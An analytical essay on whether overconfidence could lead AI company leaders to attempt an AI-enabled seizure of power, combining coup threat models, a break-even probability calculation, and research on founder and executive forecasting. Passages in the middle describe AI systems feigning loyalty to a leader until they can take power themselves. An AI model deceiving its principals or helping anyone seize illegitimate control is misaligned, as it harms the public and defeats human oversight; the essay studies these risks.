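# Founders' overconfidence and the expected value of an unprecedented seizure of power

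## Why would a leader's overconfidence matter to an attempt to seize power?

Overconfidence means having more faith in one's abilities, prospects or knowledge than the facts support. Psychologists and economists have looked for it in students sitting exams, in managers drawing up budgets and, at length, in people who start companies. The stakes in most of these cases are modest. A founder who misjudges the odds, for example, loses some years and investors' money. Writers on AI risk have suggested that the same error could do far more harm if the leader of an AI company were considering using its systems to take power.

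A seizure attempt is an illegitimate bid by one person or a small group to take lasting control of a state, or of the world, using advanced AI. As far as the public record shows, nobody has made one. Anyone considering an attempt would therefore have to guess the chance of success, and a person who habitually guesses too high might go ahead when someone with better judgment would not.

### Who holds the worry

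The fullest argument that AI could help a small group seize power is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and these people can refuse. Forethought argues that if AI systems did their work and obeyed one person, that check would disappear, and a very small group, or one person, could take over a state, even an established democracy. It lists the leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most capable systems, among the people most likely to try, alongside heads of state and military officials. It adds that the new rulers could hold power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might end in control over the rest of the world.

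The claim applies to AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development, which Forethought described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the day. Forethought also thinks that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough, and that leaders might contemplate a seizure only when a clear opportunity arises. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, says in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he does not think anyone at the leading companies is explicitly planning such a coup today.

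In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guess at a probability of between 2% and 20% that a CEO uses AI to become dictator. This range assumes that humanity avoids a takeover by the AI systems themselves. Someone who gives AI takeover a 25% chance would lower the range to between 1.5% and 15%. The team thinks the probability is higher if small groups acting together are included, but does not say by how much.

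These are one team's guesses, with no record of similar events to draw on, and each combines the chance that a CEO tries to seize power with the chance that the attempt succeeds. A figure of 6% could mean a 10% chance of an attempt with a 60% chance of success, or a 60% chance of an attempt with a 10% chance of success. The risk of dictatorship is the same in both cases, but the chance of a failed attempt is 4% in the first and 54% in the second. Widespread overconfidence among leaders would push the world towards the second case, and a failed attempt could itself do great harm. The AI Futures Project does not separate the two chances. Its scenario assumes a power-hungry CEO who acts when the opportunity comes, and the team leaves readers to judge how dubious that assumption is.

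People inside the companies have also voiced this fear, sometimes about one another. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should control a new for-profit company. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed the other two principals, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* dates the email to 20 September. It became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* reproduces the main passages. Sutskever told Musk that the proposed terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI). Musk had said that he did not want such control, but Sutskever answered that he might well choose to keep it when the time came. Sutskever urged the group not to build "a structure where you could become a dictator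 if you chose to", and said that part of OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman also asked Altman how AGI connected to his political goals.

OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, says that it rejected Musk's terms (majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive) because giving one man unilateral control would be contrary to its mission. OpenAI published that account while fighting Musk in court, so it is one party's version. The email is better evidence because it was written at the time, to the people its writers were worried about. It is evidence that they were afraid, but it doesn't show that either man planned to seize anything.

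In October 2026, Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* first reported. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes them. One is an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and another is a merger of the main laboratories' research into a single consortium. In the third, a single developer builds AI that can improve itself, gains overwhelming economic power and cuts every rival off from computing hardware. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), he spoke at an internal meeting in the week of 13 October and included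 the third scenario to make the analysis complete, without recommending it.

In the scenario he described, one company defeats its competitors, which falls short of controlling a state. He has also made the point more broadly in public. On a podcast quoted in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said AI could go badly wrong if humans lose control to AI systems or if "one person or company or country gets way too powerful relative to everybody else".

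### Is an attempt a bad bet?

An obvious objection is that the head of a leading AI company has little motive to seize power. Such a leader already has great wealth and influence, and can expect more of both without breaking any law. An attempt to seize power would put all of that at risk, along with the leader's liberty and perhaps life. On this view, no sensible person in that position would take the gamble, so the worry assumes that leaders are foolish or fanatical.

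Whether a gamble is attractive depends on its odds. Nobody knows the true odds of a seizure attempt, so the leader relies on a private estimate. A short expected-value calculation shows how high that estimate would have to be for the attempt to look worthwhile.

Let S be the value to the leader of a successful attempt, F the value of a failed one, and N the value of not trying. Economists call N the outside option: what the leader can expect if no attempt takes place. If the chance of success is p, an attempt has the expected value

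p × S + (1 − p) × F

and it beats not trying when this sum is greater than N. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of success at which trying and not trying are worth the same:

p* = (N − F) / (S − F)

Suppose S = 1, F = 0 and N = 0.35. Then p* = (0.35 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.35, or 35%. A leader with these values expects to gain by trying if they put the chance of success at 40%, but not if they put it at 30%.

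Setting success at 1 and failure at 0 only fixes the scale. Values of 10, −10 and −3 for S, F and N give the same 35%, because the formula depends only on where N lies between the other two. An N of 0.35 means that the leader sees his present life as 35% of the way up from ruin to triumph. The sceptic about motive can accept the formula but dispute that number, arguing that someone with billions of dollars and influence with governments is already most of the way up. If N is 0.9, then p* is 90%, and only extraordinary confidence in success would justify the risk.

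The sceptic's case is therefore strong for a leader who feels secure. It weakens if the leader expects to lose his position anyway, for instance because a rival will get there first or a government will take over the company. N would then be low even for a billionaire, and at N = 0.1 an estimate just above 10% is enough. This sort of fear has already figured in the industry's quarrels. In the 2017 email, Sutskever reminded Musk that Musk feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and said that he and Brockman shared the concern.

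Values can also rule out an attempt. If a leader would find ruling by force worse than carrying on as before, S is below N, p* is above 100%, and no estimate of the odds, however inflated, makes the attempt worthwhile. A leader who sincerely regards one company's dominance as terrible is presumably close to this position. Overconfidence is dangerous only in someone who wants to rule by force, which is why the AI Futures Project's assumption of a power-hungry CEO matters so much. Such a leader's estimate can decide whether he makes the attempt. If his threshold is 35%, raising the estimate from 20% to 50% makes the attempt seem worthwhile, but an error that leaves the estimate on the same side of the threshold does not change the decision.

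A leader could easily misjudge his chances of seizing power because he would depend on AI systems whose goals he cannot inspect, according to the AI Futures Project. A CEO who takes power with loyal AI would look much the same from the outside as one whom disloyal AI is using until it can discard him. The team writes that a leader attempting this may need to be "unreasonably confident" that his systems are on his side. Forethought similarly writes that a coup with deceptive AI systems might succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

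Suppose there is a 70% chance that the systems are loyal, and that an attempt with loyal systems has a 50% chance of lasting success. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, the break-even point in the example above. A leader who assumes his systems are loyal puts the chance at 50% and goes ahead. The AI Futures Project hopes that the risk of betrayal may deter people from trying, but it can deter only those who take it into account.

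### Ways of being wrong about the odds

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors, and a person can make one without the others.

Overestimation means rating one's performance or chance of success too highly. A founder overestimates, for example, if she gives her company an 80% chance of lasting five years when its true chance is 40%. This is the error that directly affects p in the formula.

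Overplacement is the mistaken belief that one is better than comparable others. A chief executive overplaces himself if he ranks himself the best negotiator of ten when six of the others get better terms. A would-be ruler who overplaced himself would have a reason to ignore other people's failures, because he would believe those people were less able than he is.

Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, for instance by giving ranges that are too narrow. A finance director is overprecise if they are "90% sure" each year that revenue will fall within a certain range but are wrong every other year. Overprecision alone has no effect on a single take-it-or-leave-it gamble. A leader who thinks the chance of success is somewhere between 10% and 60%, and 35% on average, faces the same expected value as one who is certain it is 35%. Overprecision does harm before the decision,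 because people who feel certain see little reason to wait, ask for advice or look for more evidence.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new case, and the base rate is the share of those cases that succeeded. If 100 restaurants opened in a city in one year and 45 were still open five years later, the base rate of five-year survival is 45%. Someone planning a new restaurant takes the inside view if he forecasts from the details of his own plan, such as the menu, location and savings, and the outside view if he starts from the 45%. People who stay with the inside view are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a plan's time, cost and risk even when similar plans are known to have run over. A student commits it if she has handed in her last four essays late but expects to finish the fifth a day early.

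The outside view, which estimates the odds from similar past cases, is hard to apply to an attempt to seize power because people can dispute which cases are similar. Political scientists have counted how often coups succeed, but none of those coups was backed by advanced AI.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. One seizure attempt would provide almost no evidence about whether a leader's 60% estimate was sound, since a 60% chance allows for both success and failure. Thousands of founders make similar forecasts about their companies, and within a few years anyone can see how many of those companies survived.

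## How far do founders overestimate their chances?

Much of what people repeat about founders' optimism comes from a survey done in the spring of 1985. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed the answers of 2,994 Americans who had become business owners in 1984 or 1985. All belonged to the National Federation of Independent Business, an association of small firms. About two-thirds had started their business, and most of the others had bought one. Nearly half were in retail.

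The owners answered two questions on a scale from 0 chances in 10 to 10 in 10. One was "What are the odds of your business succeeding?" The other was about the odds of "any business like yours".

Earlier counts suggested that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, so Cooper and colleagues predicted that owners would give themselves at most an even chance of success. On average, owners put their own chances at 8.1 in 10 and those of businesses like theirs at 5.9 in 10.

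| Chances of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |
| 9 in 10 | 20% | 5% |
| 8 in 10 | 19% | 12% |
| 7 in 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 6 in 10 | 4% | 9% |
| 5 in 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 in 10 or lower | 5% | 22% |

Of the owners, 81% gave themselves at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, while 39% gave similar businesses odds that good. Cooper and colleagues compared each owner's two answers and found that 68% rated their own chances higher, 27% the same and 5% lower. Even among the owners who were certain of success, about a third gave businesses like theirs an even chance or worse.

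Confidence was also almost unrelated to preparation. Earlier research had linked nine factors to success, including a college education, business partners, previous ownership of a business and more starting capital. Together they explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. Owners with a college education were about a fifth of a point more confident than the rest on the ten-point scale. Owners who had just started were as confident as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

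These owners had good reason to think about their odds, since half had invested $20,000 or more and the median owner worked at least 60 hours a week. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the commitment itself produced some of the optimism. Psychologists have found that people tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, for example after taking a job or betting on a horse. If this explains most of the 8.1, most of the optimism came after the decision and cannot have caused it. The worry about a seizure of power is that a leader will overestimate the odds beforehand, so the survey is weaker evidence for that worry than it first appears.

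It is also hard to say how wrong the owners were. The median owner had been in business for a year, and a firm that has lasted a year has better prospects than a new one. In one government study that Cooper and colleagues cite, 46% of businesses had closed or changed hands within a year and a half, and 71% within four and a half years. So 29 of every 54 businesses that lasted a year and a half, or 54%, also lasted four and a half years. That 54% is a fairer base rate for these owners than the 29% for new businesses. It is still far below 81%, but "changed hands" includes owners who sold at a profit. The owners in the survey also decided for themselves what success meant and by when, and some may have meant only making a living.

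The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is less affected by this vagueness, because an owner presumably used the same idea of success for both answers. It looks like overplacement, unless the association's members were much better than their competitors. The paper could not show whether they were, since it describes the first stage of a study that was to follow the firms for two more years.

### Forecasts and what became of the firms

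A better test is to record a founder's forecast at the start and check later whether the firm still exists. *Entrepreneurial optimism and survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2012) did this for people setting up businesses in the United States and for start-ups in Finland. New founders were too optimistic on average. Some were far too optimistic, while a small group held unbiased beliefs.

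The average founder was also overoptimistic about their firm's survival. Survival is a cruder measure than success, since a firm can survive for years without doing well, but researchers can check it. This finding is the most direct evidence of overestimation, because it compares each forecast with what happened.

Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen (2014), in *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival*, found that founders' forecasts barely distinguished the ventures that survived from those that did not.

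Confidence that is unrelated to survival is a worse problem than simple optimism. Suppose 50 founders give their firms a 90% chance of survival and another 50 give theirs 70%. If 30 firms in the first group and 20 in the second survive, the true rates are 60% and 40%. Every forecast was 30 points too high, and an investor could correct for this by subtracting 30 points from each. Now suppose that 25 firms survive in each group. The more confident founders did no better than the others, so the forecasts don't help an investor choose between firms, and the investor might as well use the 50% base rate for all of them. The founders whom Hyytinen and colleagues studied were close to the second case.

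About a quarter of the founders gave no estimate for the survival of a typical venture. Those who did were less overoptimistic. A founder without a figure for typical ventures has no outside view to start from and must rely on the details of her own plan.

In Finland at least, Hyytinen and colleagues found that optimism came before the decision to start a firm, since people with optimistic views were more likely to go on to become entrepreneurs. This is what one would expect if high estimates lead people to start firms, although optimistic people may also differ in other ways that make them more likely to do so. Some researchers dispute that founders are overconfident at all. Chwolka and Raith set out to "debunk the myth of the overconfident entrepreneur", arguing that rational choices can look like overconfidence.

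### Does confidence lead people to start?

Evidence from more countries points the same way as the Finnish result. *I think I can, I think I can* (Koellinger, Minniti and Schade, 2005) used 2001 survey data from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor on more than 40,000 people in 18 countries. Interviewers asked each person whether they had the knowledge, skill and experience to start a business. Among entrepreneurs 81% said yes, compared with 32% of everyone else.

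The researchers then controlled for country, age, income, education, work status and other attitudes such as fear of failure. People who believed they had the skills were still 5.6 percentage points more likely to be starting a business. That is a large difference, since only 6% of the sample were doing so, and no other factor mattered as much.

The survey did not test whether respondents had the skills, so it measures confidence, some of which was surely justified. Koellinger and colleagues argue from indirect evidence that much of it was not. About 55% of people in Hungary and Argentina thought they had the necessary skills, compared with 24% in Sweden and 11% in Japan, and real ability is unlikely to differ so much. In Argentina, 64% of people with only a secondary education were confident in their skills, compared with 33% of those with some graduate education, so people do not seem to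 have assessed their abilities carefully. The countries with the highest share of confident people also had the highest share of entrepreneurs.

A survey at a single date cannot show whether founders were confident in their skills before they began setting up a business. Someone who is already renting premises has good reason to tell an interviewer, and herself, that she has the skills to run a shop.

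Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the decision themselves. They can also rule out other reasons for risky entry. Many firms would close even if no founder overestimated anything, because some founders plan to make a quick profit and leave, and others know the odds are long but think the prize is worth it. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) uses a game designed to separate overconfidence from willingness to gamble.

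Each player begins a round with $10 and learns the market's capacity, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The players then decide simultaneously whether to enter. Anyone who stays out keeps the $10. The experimenters rank the entrants, and the top-ranked ones, up to the market's capacity, share $50, with higher ranks getting more. Every other entrant loses the $10.

| Entrant's rank | Capacity 2 | Capacity 4 | Capacity 6 | Capacity 8 |
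|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | $20 | $14 | $11 |
| 2 | $17 | $15 | $12 | $10 |
| 3 | loses $10 | $10 | $10 | $8 |
| 4 | loses $10 | $5 | $7 | $7 |
| 5 | loses $10 | loses $10 | $5 | $6 |
| 6 | loses $10 | loses $10 | $2 | $4 |
| 7 | loses $10 | loses $10 | loses $10 | $3 |
| 8 | loses $10 | loses $10 | loses $10 | $2 |

In a round with a capacity of 4, if nine players enter, the top four share $50 and the other five lose $10 each, so the entrants as a group break even. The average winner gains $12.50, and a player who stays out neither gains nor loses. The formula for the break-even probability gives (0 + 10) / (12.5 + 10), or 44%, which is also the average entrant's chance of finishing in the top four. With a tenth entrant, the group loses money.

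In half of the 24 rounds, the experimenters assigned the ranks at random. In the other half, the ranks depended on how well each player solved puzzles (in two of the eight sessions) or did on a quiz about sports and current events (in the other six). The same people played both kinds of round, so a player who enjoyed gambling would enter often in both. Entering more often when skill decided the ranks suggested that the player thought himself better than the rest. Nobody learned their rank until the end, so players could not adjust to poor results. Players also forecast how many people would enter each round, so Camerer and Lovallo could check whether players had merely underestimated how many others would enter.

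Players entered more often when the ranks depended on skill. Most of them forecast that many others would enter but entered anyway, apparently because they believed the others would lose. Entry was highest in sessions where the experimenters had told volunteers in advance that their earnings would depend on skill. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others had also come because they expected to do well, an error Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

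Players who make this mistake can lose money by entering. Suppose that 15 players face a capacity of 4 and each thinks he has a 60% chance of finishing in the top four. Each expects to gain 0.6 × $12.50 − 0.4 × $10 = $3.50, so all of them enter. Their real chance is 4 in 15, or 27%. Four players win $50 in total and the other eleven lose $110 in total, so the average player loses $4.

The finding is famous, but later experiments gave it little support. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, noted that six of the eight original sessions had contained only men, who are usually more overconfident than women. They ran the game again in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women, the original payoffs and similar tasks, and found only very weak evidence of extra entry in the skill rounds. People who had volunteered for a contest of skill entered less often,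 the opposite of the original result. The women among them did worse than the men on the sports and current events quiz and stayed out more often, which was sensible. In a second experiment, players added numbers, a task at which men and women did equally well. They entered no more often when skill decided the ranks, and volunteering for a contest of skill made no difference.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the contest. In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, overconfidence increased entry in markets where skill decided the outcome but had no effect where chance did, much as Camerer and Lovallo's explanation would predict. Players at every level of confidence also sought out uncertain odds when the result depended on their own skill, so some of the extra entry may come from a preference for such contests. When experimenters have varied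 the difficulty of the task, players have crowded into contests over easy tasks but not difficult ones.

The laboratory evidence therefore shows that overconfidence can cause people to enter a market, but not that it reliably does. The surveys found a link between confidence and starting a business in many countries, but they cannot separate cause from effect as well as experiments can.

### Which kind of overconfidence, and when

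Overconfidence could lead people to start firms without harming those firms. Cooper and colleagues thought optimism might help owners work the long hours a new business needs and carry on after setbacks, and so raise their chances of success. Published studies conflict on whether optimism has this effect.

Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022), in *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because researchers had mixed different types of overconfidence and different phases of a venture's life. They pooled 62 studies and found that the effects varied by type (overestimation, overplacement or overprecision) and across three phases.

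*The Curse of Overconfidence*, an article for managers from Smith School of Business, gives more detail about a meta-analysis that it does not name but that matches this one in the number of studies, the three types of overconfidence and the three phases. The article defines the phases as before, during and after launch. The only clearly negative effect tended to appear after launch, and usually only when founders were overprecise.

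This makes sense, because sales figures and customers' complaints begin to arrive after launch, and a founder who is too sure of her beliefs will discount them. Elspeth Murray, who directs the school's Centre for Business Venturing, says in the article that confidence can narrow founders' attention until they dismiss important signals as noise. One of her examples is Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. Holmes is an awkward example, because a court sentenced her to 11 years in prison for defrauding investors, and a founder can mislead investors without believing her own claims.

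Overprecision may also play a part before launch. Vörös's *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation* linked overprecision to the creation of new ventures, using data from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor. Both results can be true, since the same certainty could keep a founder from doubting her decision to start and later keep her from changing course.

None of this measures how far founders overestimate their chances. Kraft and colleagues studied how overconfidence affects ventures, and founders can overestimate their chances even when doing so is harmless or useful to the business. The apparently mild effects of overconfidence at the start of a business are also poor grounds for expecting mild effects in an attempt to seize power. A founder who finds that she lacks a skill can learn it, hire someone who has it or sell the company, whereas a person who had tried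 to seize power and then found that the plan was flawed would have few such options.

### Does experience help?

Founders who know their industry seem to forecast better. Hyytinen and colleagues found that, in both the United States and Finland, founders were less optimistic if they had more education and more experience of the industry they were entering. This is the strongest evidence for this because they compared the founders' expectations with what happened to their firms.

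In the survey of American owners, by contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that owners who had worked in business before rated their own odds further above those of similar firms than other owners did. The difference was almost half a point out of ten. The gap was also about a third of a point larger among owners who had supervised staff. Their confidence may have been justified, since some earlier studies had found that people with such backgrounds did better. Owners who had run a business before were no more cautious about their own odds than first-time owners.

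In the 18-country survey, people still setting up a business were more confident in their skills than those whose business had been paying wages or profits for more than three and a half years. Koellinger and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence among beginners, because people who have survived in a market for years ought to feel more capable than newcomers. Experience may have taught the established owners how hard business is. But the question was about starting a business, and someone who last did so ten years ago might reasonably doubt that he could do it again today.

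Research on overconfidence in general is divided about the effect of experience. Danková and Servátka cite some studies in which experts were more overconfident than novices and others in which overconfidence fell with experience. Founders get little practice at forecasting their chances. A weather forecaster can check a forecast against the result every day, but someone who starts three companies in twenty years has only three results to learn from, and each reflects luck and the state of the economy as well as the quality of the forecast.

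## Do executives and AI company leaders forecast any better?

Unlike most founders, people who run large companies have usually spent decades in business, employ staff to prepare forecasts, and can see from each year's accounts how far off their last forecasts were. If practice cured overconfidence, many of them would no longer be overconfident. The leaders of the biggest AI companies now belong to this group, although several are also founders.

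Economists have looked at what executives do with their own money and at how their numerical forecasts compare with what happened. Researchers cannot test chief executives with survival forecasts, as they do founders, because large companies rarely close within five years, so a forecast that one will survive is nearly always right.

### Betting on one's own company

A stock option is the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. If an executive can buy at $100 while the shares trade at $140, the option is 40% "in the money", and using it brings an immediate gain of $40 a share. American executives' options typically last ten years, and executives can almost always use all of them after four. They may not sell their options or bet against their company's shares.

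A chief executive's pay, shareholdings and reputation already depend on one company, so a cautious one would exercise stock options well before they expire, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. One who holds options into their tenth and final year is betting heavily that the shares will keep rising. *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) describes a measure of overconfidence that the two economists based on this bet ten years earlier. It classes chief executives as "Longholders" if they ever entered an option's final year still holding it when it was at least 40% in the money. The 40% threshold comes from a model of a risk-averse executive with two-thirds of his wealth in company stock.

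The measure sorts chief executives only roughly into two groups, and it doesn't show the size of anyone's error. About 20% were Longholders in data for 1980 to 1994, and about 40% in later data. This may be because companies granted many more options in the late 1990s, which gave executives more chances to hold one too long. Two databases that should identify the same people in recent years agree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.56 (perfect agreement would be 1).

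*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) models how overconfident chief executives invest their companies' money. In the model, such an executive overestimates the return on every investment by a fraction Δ. Ignoring interest, a company should invest until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar, but the overconfident executive continues until it returns only 1 / (1 + Δ). If Δ is 25%, he invests until the last dollar returns 80 cents, because he expects it to return a full dollar (0.80 × 1.25 = 1).

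An overconfident executive overspends this much only if his company has enough cash or can borrow safely. If it has to sell new shares, he thinks investors are paying too little for them, so he sells fewer and invests less. His spending should therefore follow the company's cash flow (the money its operations bring in) more closely than other executives' spending does. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern among 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994, and it was strongest in firms that depended on selling shares.

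In this model, the need for other people's money restrains an executive who never doubts himself. The seizure attempt Forethought describes would need few people's consent, so it might lack such a restraint.

Takeovers are a harsher test because investors react to them within days. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied 394 large firms over the same years and found that Longholders had 65% higher odds of buying another company. If other chief executives had a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, a Longholder's chance would be about 15%. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.9% under a Longholder and 0.12% under anyone else, or $90 million and $12 million for a company worth $10 billion. The main results also held when they identified overconfident executives from the words business journalists used about them, such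 as "confident" and "optimistic".

Chief executives may keep their stock options for reasons other than overconfidence. They might know good news that investors don't, or they might simply enjoy risk. But Malmendier and Tate found that those who held their options too long did not, on average, beat the S&P 500, which is evidence against inside knowledge. These executives also preferred to pay for takeovers in cash and to buy companies in other lines of business, which would be odd for people who enjoy risk.

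Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, add that some executives may be putting off a tax bill, may have hedged their holdings, or may work for boards that forbid them to cash in. The paper examines Longholders' traits using reports from ghSMART, a consulting firm that interviews candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each. Of more than 2,600 candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those were Longholders. The nine had scored lower than the other 58 on analytical skill, listening, openness to criticism and general ability, which is roughly how psychologists describe overconfident people. But the finding is based on only nine people, and ghSMART did not rate overconfidence itself.

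In *Does CEOs holding of vested options measure overconfidence*, Bayat followed chief executives from one firm to another and concluded that their decisions to hold options depend largely on the state of the firm and the market. If so, some Longholders may be ordinary executives in unusual circumstances. Even if the measure is sound, it is better evidence that overconfidence varies among chief executives than that most of them overestimate their chances.

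### How often finance chiefs are right

A more direct method is to ask executives for forecasts and compare them with what happens. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey did this in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveying American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

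The two figures mark the ends of an 80% range, so returns should fall inside it about 80% of the time. They did so 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, for example from −3% to 11.5%, whereas the middle 80% of past yearly returns covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of respondents gave a range that wide. The CFOs widened their ranges when markets were turbulent, but too little, and only 24.1% of the ranges in those quarters contained the return.

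The study's more than 13,300 forecasts cover only 40 outcomes, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. Most of those returns overlapped in time, so one crash could distort a large share of the results. In the survey from the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 CFOs gave a range that included the 47.2% fall that followed. The usual response rate was also only 5% to 8%, and executives who answer such surveys may be surer of their views than those who ignore them.

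Later data make the crash a poor explanation. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added the surveys from late 2011 to 2017, when nothing like 2008 happened, and the CFOs did worse. Only 24.0% of their ranges contained the actual return, which lowered the figure for the whole period to 31.5%.

On average, however, the CFOs forecast a return of about 5.0%, and the actual average was about the same, so they were not too optimistic. Their error was overprecision, which by itself would not make a single gamble look better than it is. But they had no control over the stock market, and people may find it easier to be impartial about an index than about their own plans.

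Because many CFOs answered repeatedly, Boutros and colleagues could also see whether they learned. After a return fell outside their range, CFOs widened their next range by about 2 points, from 12.3. At that rate, a CFO would need some 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points that the longer history of returns suggests. But the CFOs adjusted less each time, from 3 points after the first miss to nothing by the ninth. Those who began with the worst ranges also learned the least, widening their ranges by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for those who began with the best. Founders seldom get such regular feedback, and even with it the CFOs did not learn how uncertain the market was.

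Executives also seem to give overly narrow ranges for their own businesses. In 2007, Ben-David and colleagues asked CFOs for the same three figures about the return on their companies' investments that year. The answers implied a typical variation of about 5 points around the expected return. Among public companies, the comparable variation in the return on capital had been 36.5 points. CFOs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to do so for their own projects, and their companies invested and borrowed slightly more. The researchers do not claim that overprecision caused the extra spending, since companies inclined to spend more may hire confident people.

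Managers forecasting their own company's sales are in a position closer to the founder's, since they have a stake in the result and some control over it. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) used a confidential survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which managers had little reason to exaggerate. Nearly 70% worked in finance, mostly as CFOs, and most of the others were chief executives or owners. On average, their forecasts of sales growth were not too high, but they expected to miss by about 4 percentage points and missed by about 18.

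They also put too much weight on how business was going at the time. For each extra percentage point of current sales growth, they overestimated the next year's growth by a further 0.2 points, so a manager whose sales were growing 30 points faster than another's would overshoot by 6 points more. The same habit could inflate forecasts at the leading AI companies, which have grown very quickly.

Small firms' forecasts were too optimistic in two studies. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, paid 6,594 American firms, most of them small, to predict their sales over the next three months. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of the true figure, and the average forecast was 16% too high. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed nearly 1,000 entrepreneurs in Utah, who overestimated their revenue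 growth for the next month by 5%. Their 80% ranges were 21 points too narrow. Yang and colleagues compare this with 27.7 points for CFOs, though the CFOs were predicting the stock market a year ahead.

Managers of large firms therefore seem to avoid founders' general optimism but to be just as sure of themselves. Some of their advantage may come from their staff. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had professional sales forecasters, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten. A leader considering a secret attempt to seize power would be unlikely to have that kind of help.

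### What AI company leaders have predicted

No comparable survey covers the people who run AI companies. But they make predictions in public, and their private ones sometimes come out in lawsuits or interviews. Five of these predictions have a date and an outcome that outsiders can at least partly check.

| Who and when | Forecast, target or plan | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2018 | 0% chance that OpenAI would be relevant beside Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change in its execution and resources | OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022 | Too low, unless the change counts |
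| OpenAI, December 2024 | A billion users within about a year | A billion weekly users, but only in 2026 | Too high |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | More than 80% of Anthropic's own new code in May 2026 | Too high |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research "intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI announced one that month | On time, by OpenAI's measure |
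| Anthropic, for growth in 2026 | Growth of 10 times in a year | Growth at a yearly rate of about 80 times in the first quarter | Too low |

Musk wrote "0%. Not 1%." in a 2018 email, after he had failed to win control of OpenAI and left its board earlier that year. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during their legal dispute. He could fairly answer that OpenAI then made the change he had asked for, by setting up a for-profit arm and raising a lot of money, in which case events never tested his forecast.

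The forecast was also about someone else's company. Owners in the 1985 survey rated similar businesses well below their own, so a low estimate of a rival's chances could reflect overplacement as easily as pessimism. A leader who underrates the people who would resist him will overestimate his own chance of success.

Amodei's prediction, made at the Council on Foreign Relations, was about code in general. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure only for Anthropic's own code, which is probably a favourable case. The company says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast and at least eight months after the deadline. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and a sceptic who had predicted 20% for May 2026 would have been much further off than Amodei.

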